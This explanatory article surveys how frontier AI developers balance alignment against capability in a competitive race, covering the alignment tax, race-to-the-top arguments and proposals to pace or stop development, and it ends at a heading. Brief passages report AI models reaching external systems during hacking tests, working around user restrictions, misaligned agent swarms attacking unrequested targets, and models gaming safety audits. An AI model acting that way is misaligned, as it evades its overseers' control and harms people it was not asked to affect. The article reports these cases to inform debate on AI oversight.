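# How AI developers balance alignment work against capability development in a competitive race

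## What alignment effort is and what it is traded against

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developer and users intend and avoid causing harm. Capability is what the system can do, which developers usually measure by scores on tasks such as programming or mathematics. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build models at or near the highest level of capability. Each has to divide limited computing power ("compute"), specialist staff and time between making models safer and making them more capable, knowing that its rivals face the same choice.

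### From training to release

A language model first learns to predict text across a very large body of data, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical document released with them, lists training data that includes public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and skill but does not make it consistently helpful.

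Post-training supplies that habit. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, followed by preference optimization, where training favors the answers that raters liked better. In the best-known version of preference optimization, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model to predict people's ratings and uses its predictions as a reward. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer usually go through more reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a now common form in which a simple program checks the result, for instance by running the code the model wrote.

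Safety training is part of post-training and uses the same methods as the rest of it. Developers use examples and ratings to teach the model, for example, to refuse a request for help with a weapon or to admit what it does not know. A single training run often teaches both helpfulness and restraint, which makes capability work and safety work hard to separate.

Developers save snapshots of the model during training and test them. Before the June 2026 release, Anthropic checked for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, compliance with harmful requests, and signs of deception. Outside testers, including the research group METR and the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own tests. The developer then decides what protections to put around the model. Anthropic released one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners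 with some safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller programs that screen for topics such as cyberattacks. In Anthropic's own apps, the classifiers pass a flagged request to a weaker model.

Monitoring continues once people are using the model, and the problems it finds can lead the developer to return to training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. While trying out a model built for very long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found that the model followed instructions less reliably over long sessions. It changed the training, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that tracks the direction of a whole session and can pause it.

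### Safety training and safety research

Unlike safety training, which changes one model, safety research is meant to produce methods and knowledge that developers can apply to many models, including future ones. Examples include how to read a model's internal workings and how to supervise work that people can no longer check.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from Leike's time leading safety work at OpenAI, separates the cost of finding a general solution to alignment from the cost of aligning today's models. Finding a general solution, if one exists, is a one-time cost, and Leike argues that it shouldn't be counted towards the cost of today's models because they don't need it. The essay also argues that training alone isn't enough, because more capable models will at some point stop responding to the same techniques. A developer that only refines its current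 training process therefore gains little for the generation of models after next.

A company that does more safety training does not necessarily do more alignment research, or vice versa. One company can work hard to teach its next model to refuse dangerous requests and learn nothing about whether the method will work on a stronger model. Another can fund a large research group whose findings don't affect a product for years. Either company could say it invests heavily in safety. Competition probably affects the two kinds of work differently too, since customers see the results of safety training every day but would not notice if a research project slipped by a year.

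### Three senses of "alignment weight"

"Alignment weight" can reasonably mean a coefficient in training, a share of resources, or the influence that safety has on a decision to release a model or wait. It is not an established technical term. To see how these meanings differ, suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 1 (all the numbers here are invented).

During post-training the developer rewards the model both for doing tasks well and for behaving safely. In its simplest form the quantity that training tries to maximize is:

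total reward = task reward + λ × safety reward − β × drift from the starting model

The developer chooses λ and β, and λ directly sets the weight on alignment. With λ at 0.5, the imaginary model helps with one dangerous request in fifty. With λ at 1, it helps with one in five hundred, but it also refuses more requests from chemistry students and scores one point lower on a coding test. The drift term protects skills the model already has. Sun and colleagues list it as one of two common protections, along with mixing general training data back in. A large β preserves old abilities but also limits how far safety training can change the model. In a real run, the proportion of safety examples in the data and the instructions to raters have much the same effect as λ, so an outsider could not determine the weight on alignment from a single number.

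Over the six months before launch, the company uses 1,000 units of R&D compute, which covers research and training but not serving customers. Safety training takes 30 units, safety testing 20 and safety research 10. The safety share is 6% if all three count and 1% if only research does. The value of λ can't be calculated from either figure, since the company can double it without buying more chips.

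For example, an outside tester might find in mid-February that a company's new model, several hours into a task, sometimes works around a restriction the user set. A proper fix would take five weeks, but a rival has just announced a launch for March 10. The company puts safety ahead of its schedule if it waits for the fix, but not if it ships on time and promises to patch the problem later. Even a developer with a high λ and a generous research budget could decide to ship on time.

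Companies do face this last kind of choice, and it matters who makes it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI.

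Developers can delay training as well as releases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening its controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal hacking tests. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to a statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Such a pause delays development but barely changes the share of compute used for safety.

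### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the usual name for what a developer gives up to align a system. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines it as the extra developer time, compute, money or lost performance involved in making a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. At one extreme, the entry says, there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, the tax is maximal: alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

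Researchers who want a number usually narrow the definition to test scores. For Sun and colleagues the tax is a simple difference:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A result below zero is a negative alignment tax, meaning the method made the model better at the tests. The result depends heavily on which model is used as the "before". A model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use, so almost any post-training will look like a gain against it. Leike reports that people preferred InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was more than a hundred times smaller. That is good evidence that customers want a model that tries to help. But it doesn't show how much, if at all, the safety part of the training lowered performance, and Leike adds that the comparison doesn't account for content restrictions.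 A cleaner baseline would be a model with the same post-training but without the safety examples.

Lost capability is the most studied form of the tax. Sun and colleagues attribute part of it to interference, in which the adjustments that make a model safer can disturb the parameters that support other skills. They also name poor data, badly calibrated refusals and the quirks of particular benchmarks as causes.

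A developer can sometimes use extra compute to recover the performance lost to alignment, and Leike uses the amount of extra compute to measure the loss. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the compute, an alignment tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%. Safeguards outside the model also add computation with each check and can slow the reply.

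Ordinary capability tests can entirely miss a model's refusals of legitimate requests, which developers call over-refusal. Anthropic tests for over-refusal by sending the model harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. If a model refuses to answer a biology teacher's question, it is a less capable product for that teacher, even if it scored well on a biology exam.

Alignment work can also delay a release. Leike lists the steps that alignment training took at the time: collecting prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuning, collecting comparisons, training the reward model, reinforcement learning and human evaluation. Most of them needed several attempts. The sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the essay, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, the company could do it in three by reusing code and data. Safeguards can delay a release too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its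 first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It held off on general access to that level of capability until it had stronger protections against misuse, and released Fable 5 to the public in June.

The term "alignment tax" predates all of these products. The idea came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in a February 2017 essay, listed in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, that alignment would add significantly to development time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the phrase in an August 2019 talk, calling the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*. He saw two ways to respond. Companies and governments could be willing to pay the tax, or researchers could reduce it until it was easy to pay.

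At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made the idea measurable in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before a model's input, then compared scores with and without them. On coding tests, the conversations lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the two largest. On a language test called Lambada, models of every size did slightly worse with them. These results are now dated, since the largest model had 52 billion parameters. Prompting is also about the lightest alignment method there is, and the researchers caution that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

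### Why a small cost matters between close rivals

Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch to another company's model. The essay's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious restrictions and saw less use than two rivals with looser ones. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

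A six-week safety check would barely affect a company two years ahead of its nearest rival, but it would use up most of the lead of a company two months ahead, which might face the same delay again with its next model. The benefit of the check is also harder to see than the lost time when the company has to decide. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues that the companies behind several embarrassing product failures probably wished afterwards that they had taken more care, but that beforehand they were more aware of the danger of being scooped by a faster rival and the chance that the precautions would prove unnecessary.

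A far larger alignment tax can be tolerable when no customer is choosing between products. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. Delay is still a problem, because capabilities may advance before the research is done.

People who study or debate where the balance should lie fall into three main camps. One holds that alignment and capability can advance together, another that capability work must slow so that safety can keep up, and a third that a slowdown led by the companies themselves is unworkable, unnecessary or self-serving. They disagree about how much safety training reduces capability, how to measure a company's safety effort, how much effort is enough, how competition affects it, and what company rules and agreements require when a rival presses ahead.

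## The view that alignment and capability can advance together

The most optimistic of the three camps holds that a developer mostly doesn't have to choose between a safe model and a capable one. Some in this camp have seen alignment methods make models more useful, while others expect customers and governments to refuse a model they can't trust. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that a careful company at the frontier leads its rivals to follow its example. These arguments are independent, and in one respect they conflict.

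### Alignment that improves the product

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it partly to make models less toxic and dangerous, and it also made them much better at conversation and ordinary tasks. In *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025), AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argues that nearly every leading developer now uses the method, or a version with AI raters, because a company that skipped it would have a worse product, whatever its views on safety. AE Studio quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which reported that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models".

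AE Studio argues that alignment can have a "negative tax", meaning that it improves a system's capabilities rather than reducing them, but doesn't claim that every method does this today. It compares alignment to solar power, which cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30 after decades of research and investment. An alignment method that looks expensive now might likewise need only early funding before companies choose it for its price and quality.

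AE Studio lists ten recent studies as evidence. In one, researchers trained models to criticize wrong solutions to math problems instead of imitating correct ones. After an hour of training on about 50,000 examples, the models matched others trained on far more data. In another, a small model was trained to find errors in other models' answers, and human judges preferred its feedback to that of much larger models.

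The list is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. Several of the studies are about solving math or planning problems, which is alignment only in a very broad sense. Another found that averaging a model's weights from before and after human-feedback training gave the best balance between alignment and the skills the model already had. That is a useful way to reduce the alignment tax, but it implies that the training had weakened those skills.

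Critics object more basically that companies will adopt any safety method that also improves their models, so the existence of such methods isn't evidence about the remaining safety work, which does require a sacrifice. If nine safety methods out of ten improve a model, every developer will use those nine, and the alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up to use the tenth. Even a method that improves the model a little involves a sacrifice if the same compute would have improved it more when used for capability work. The commercial success of human feedback also doesn't show that the restraint it teaches came without a tradeoff, since a developer could tell raters to reward only helpfulness and would probably lose no capability.

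This objection is largely right about existing methods but less convincing about undiscovered ones, because somebody has to fund the search before knowing whether the result will be profitable. AE Studio argues that capability research produces alignment progress only incidentally, which is a reason to look for it directly. Cheap methods also reach developers who don't care about safety. Gleave (2025), who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argued in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that with frontier developers in several countries, the world is only as safe as the least safe model. Gleave concluded that safety techniques must work so well that adopting them becomes a competitive advantage.

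AE Studio wants governments to speed this up with compute credits, grants and preferential contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods. One reader replied that companies could claim the money by presenting capability work as safety work. The more the two overlap, the harder it is for a government to tell which it is funding. AE Studio also concedes that methods like those on its list are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", and that a more capable model has more ways to get around oversight.

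Competition may also improve the tools for finding misbehavior. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, points to Petri, an AI auditor that puts a model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment at Anthropic, called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number researchers can try to improve step by step. Over 2025 the misalignment scores fell substantially even as models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

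Rinehart's larger argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies find safety by trying things and correcting mistakes, and that each correction makes the next one easier. By this reasoning, a developer that stops building also stops learning what it needs to know. The argument works for failures a company can notice and undo, but it is less reassuring about failures the audit misses, since a model can learn to do well on an audit without behaving well elsewhere. Rinehart grants that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

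### Alignment as a condition of deployment

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote the 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race?* for people who mainly want to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner thinks China could gain a decisive advantage by building it first, and argues that this is a reason to spend much more on alignment.

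On this view, developers will be less and less sure what their models will do as the models improve. Current methods of supervision rely on people to recognize bad behavior, and people can't reliably check 100,000 lines of code that are too complicated for them to understand. Meanwhile, the public will pay more attention. Aschenbrenner compares this to covid, which most Americans ignored in February 2020, a few weeks before it shut down the country. By the time a company has AGI, its board, its staff, the press and the national security agencies will all want to know whether it is safe, and they won't be satisfied with "probably". Even without any fear of catastrophe, few businesses would use a model that might break the law.

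The size of the incentive depends on how likely such a block is. In rough terms:

value of an alignment solution ≈ chance that safety doubts block deployment × value of deployment

Aschenbrenner suggests that a 50% chance would make alignment enormously valuable. If deployment were worth $100 billion, a solution that removed the doubts would be worth about $50 billion to the company, not counting any benefit to others. But the solution has to convince other people, so a merely promising one could be worth much less.

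Governments have since shown that they will block a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, reports in its twice-yearly report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, citing national security. OpenAI later faced similar restrictions on its Sol model. These orders cost the companies sales, as Aschenbrenner's argument predicts. But they are better evidence that a government will act against dangerous capabilities than that it will demand proof of alignment.

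The wider public response has been slower than Aschenbrenner expected. In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules. It wrote then that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. A developer that expects little resistance has less reason to seek an unambiguous solution.

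The argument also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, since it has no customers to convince. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale as centering the business plan on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. A model can do that work without being sold. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, staff use a model widely.

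In a footnote, Aschenbrenner asks whether alignment methods that become this valuable would turn into trade secrets. If they did, a company could profit from solving alignment while its rivals lacked the methods. That would weaken Amodei's case, which relies on rivals copying one another.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how one company is supposed to make the others safer. It publishes its technical safety methods, and other companies adopt them. It follows responsible practices that attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match those practices. It also publishes detailed risk analyses so that the public and governments can oversee the industry better. Amodei stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

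Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice he calls X. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He says that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one has to organize it.

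A company's safety practice can push a rival to match it through competition for staff only if job candidates can see the practice and care about it, and the rival would rather match it than lose them. A published policy or a well-known research team easily meets these conditions. A decision to test a model for three more months before the company's own staff use it probably doesn't, because outsiders may never hear about it and the delay is expensive.

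Some evidence suggests that customers also reward a careful reputation. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Anthropic's focus on safety was helping it win over big businesses. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it resisted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, however, so the downloads are weak evidence of demand for alignment. But in a February interview that Fortune (2026) covered, Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

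Amodei also acknowledges "a real tension". A leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore reduces risk only if the safety practices that rivals copy lower risk by more than the faster pace raises it. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved, or how careful OpenAI would have been, without Anthropic.

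### Which practices have spread

Published safety frameworks have spread the most. Anthropic introduced its own in September 2023, and according to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also added classifiers similar to Anthropic's against bioweapons requests. But Steven Adler (2025) points out in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that Meta took 17 months to publish a framework. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had one. The exceptions were Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

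Frameworks may have spread because of shared pressure from regulators rather than Anthropic's example, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*. The Future of Life Institute found that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The quick adoption by OpenAI and Google DeepMind is better evidence for Amodei's view, since no law yet required it. Regulation and Anthropic's example can also reinforce each other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

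Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company's systems and staff, offer a more recent test. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a signed letter published on September 18, linked to supportive posts from the heads of five companies. It called for evaluators to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its results.

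OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot involving four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to examine whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. The team will publish its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. The evaluators can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently.

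Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. So the practice reached a direct competitor in about two months, far faster than frameworks reached Meta, but in a weaker form. The cause is again uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

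The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The reviewers chose their own weights for the grades, and they gathered evidence only until June 3, before the autumn's pledges. The retreat on pauses is still hard to reconcile with a race to the top, because Anthropic was supposed to lead that race and is among the companies that retreated.

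Rivals have mostly copied practices that they can publish and afford, and have been much less willing to copy those that could weaken their position. Anthropic's experience is similar. It introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, but it doubts that it could meet the stricter requirements it once planned for more capable models. It cites a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

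### What would make this view enough by itself

Companies could rely on this view alone only if the methods that prevent the worst failures paid for themselves, along with those that make a chatbot pleasant and dependable. This would have to be true for every developer able to build a dangerous model, including one with few safety-minded staff to lose. Customers, recruits and governments would also need to tell a safe model from one that only performs well on tests, and their pressure would have to affect the models that companies keep for internal use.

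A delay of 17 months is tolerable if the practice guards against a risk several years away, but not if the risk arrives with the next model. Adler proposes to address this by pairing the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum practices that every frontier developer has to follow.

Amodei, the view's best-known advocate, doesn't think advancing alignment and capability together is enough either. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but the November essay calls for limits on how fast companies advance the frontier and for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

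## The view that capability work must slow so that safety can keep up

A company can raise its safety budget every year and still have its safety work fall behind its models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team needs eight months to understand and secure each new generation of models. If generations arrive a year apart, the team finishes four months before the next one. If AI-assisted research cuts the interval to four months, the team finishes the first generation four months late and the second eight months late. Doubling the staff might only cut the eight months to six, because some experiments can't start until others have finished, so the backlog would still grow. Supporters of a slowdown would lengthen the interval between generations, but they disagree about whether that means months, many years or an indefinite stop.

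### Amodei's argument for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. Under this approach, which he calls pacing, companies would continue training but take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

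Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation. He argues that this process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei also cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of misaligned agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumes that capability will improve in those months but alignment won't improve much. He reports milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, and so doesn't treat the problem as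 OpenAI's alone.

Neither point would justify a slowdown unless researchers could use the time well. For that reason, Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that matter, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if researchers spent an extra year or two advancing alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

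But somebody could repeat this reasoning at every stage, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. It supports slowing down now only if current models are capable enough to show the problem but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei's two concerns suggest he thinks this is true now but won't be for long.

In his verdict on 2023, he also considers mainly one use of the time, studying models. Governments and companies could have spent it preparing for a later slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier companies warned that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

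Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company hosts outside assessors, as Anthropic has since begun to do. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
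3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators matter most for verification, because a rival has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether Anthropic has. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this to mean that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

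### Carlsmith's general version

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made a broader case six months earlier in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. His argument doesn't depend on any particular incident, and it builds on *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series that divides a society's ability to handle AI into three factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

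A developer can be strong on one factor and weak on another. A company with excellent tests will still build a model it knows is dangerous if it is unwilling to wait. Being willing to wait isn't enough either, because a company with poor tests won't know when to do so. Restraint gives researchers time to improve safety methods and tests before the next model arrives, though it doesn't make anything safer directly. Carlsmith thinks opponents of slowing down often avoid this point. He argues that if they accept that humanity survives only by slowing down in some realistic cases, and still rule it out, then "our plan is to die" in those cases.

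A company can restrain itself in two ways without anyone else's consent. It can "burn a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. But burning a lead gives the company only as much time as it is ahead, and if it drops out, the companies still racing remain dangerous. Carlsmith therefore places more emphasis on collective restraint. He is fairly pessimistic about national regulation and more pessimistic about international agreements. He suggests that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to prove its case to a neutral party in at least as much detail as the builder of a nuclear plant.

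Carlsmith doesn't picture a single long pause after which the race resumes. He wants a standing system in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and in which they can actually meet it and proceed. The reason is that delay has costs too. If safe, very advanced AI would cure diseases and help prevent other disasters, people will die while they wait for it. Building on a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Carlsmith compares two rates, which in simplified form give the rule:

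keep delaying while: yearly fall in the risk of AI catastrophe > yearly background risk that safe AI would remove

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a background risk of 0.75% per person. For civilization, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe AI removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks delay could easily achieve this for several years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom counts only people alive today and uses a higher death rate, and generally finds that a delay of at most a few years is worthwhile.

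The rule doesn't depend on the starting level of risk. If someone will build the technology eventually, there is good reason to wait a year if research in that time would cut the risk from 5% to 3%, but no reason to wait if the risk would stay at 50%. Two people can therefore agree that AI is extremely dangerous and disagree completely about how long to wait, because they expect research to reduce the danger at different speeds. This difference in expectations explains much of the disagreement between those who want to pace development and those who want to stop it.

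### The case for stopping

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. Häggström says Amodei proposes slowing to 50 km/h, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He later decided that 85 was a more accurate figure than 50, after Anthropic announced that it would wait just 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future ones.

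Häggström compares capability development to a car approaching an edge. Slowing down only delays the car's arrival unless the driver can see more at the lower speed, a possibility the comparison leaves out. Amodei believes slowing down would help developers see more, because researchers have current models to study. The comparison does fit one part of the problem well, because nobody has identified the level of capability at which a misaligned model could no longer be stopped. A developer could therefore pass that level while following a careful schedule.

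Others doubt how much a year or two of study would reveal. Eli Lifland takes this view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that studies how to slow AI development. He thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown of that length probably requires an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

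Amodei's specific proposals may not gain even the year or two he asks for. In a November follow-up, he suggested that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) tests the 60-day version in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. There, the wait delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figure depends on the forecasting model's many assumptions, and the waiting period is only one of Amodei's proposals.

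The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on AI risk long before the current companies existed, is more pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that even today's most brilliant people aren't smart enough to solve alignment. As Carlsmith describes their plan, the world would stop building more advanced AI, enhance human intelligence, and have the enhanced people work on alignment. If they are right, a year or two of ordinary alignment research barely reduces the risk, and pacing fails by Carlsmith's own rule.

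Carlsmith replies that their plan would probably take more than a decade. Scientists would first have to make the enhancement work and produce enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of a human brain. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves, the same danger that misaligned AI poses. Carlsmith thinks making AI systems that can safely do alignment research is a better bet, and calls it a mistake to abandon technical work for a campaign to ban AI.

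Carlsmith also doubts that governments could enforce a stop for that long. Large AI data centers are hard to hide, but developers could easily conceal better algorithms, which steadily reduce the computing power they need. He cites a 2024 estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could hold a pause for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment.

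Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that their proposal is impractical by pointing to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. That shows how much countries can do against a threat they recognize. The example is less useful for judging whether rivals can trust each other, because the Allies were fighting an enemy and didn't need its cooperation.

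Amodei rejects a stop for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not accept that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones.

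The two sides put the burden of proof in different places. Amodei would continue until something convinced him that AI can't be made safe, whereas Lifland wants nobody to build a dangerous system until there is high confidence that it can be. While the evidence is unclear, as it is now, only Amodei's rule permits development. Lifland's rule seems the more reasonable default where a mistake would be irreversible, but it is much easier to defend for the whole world than for one company whose rivals keep developing.

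### Whether one company should stop alone

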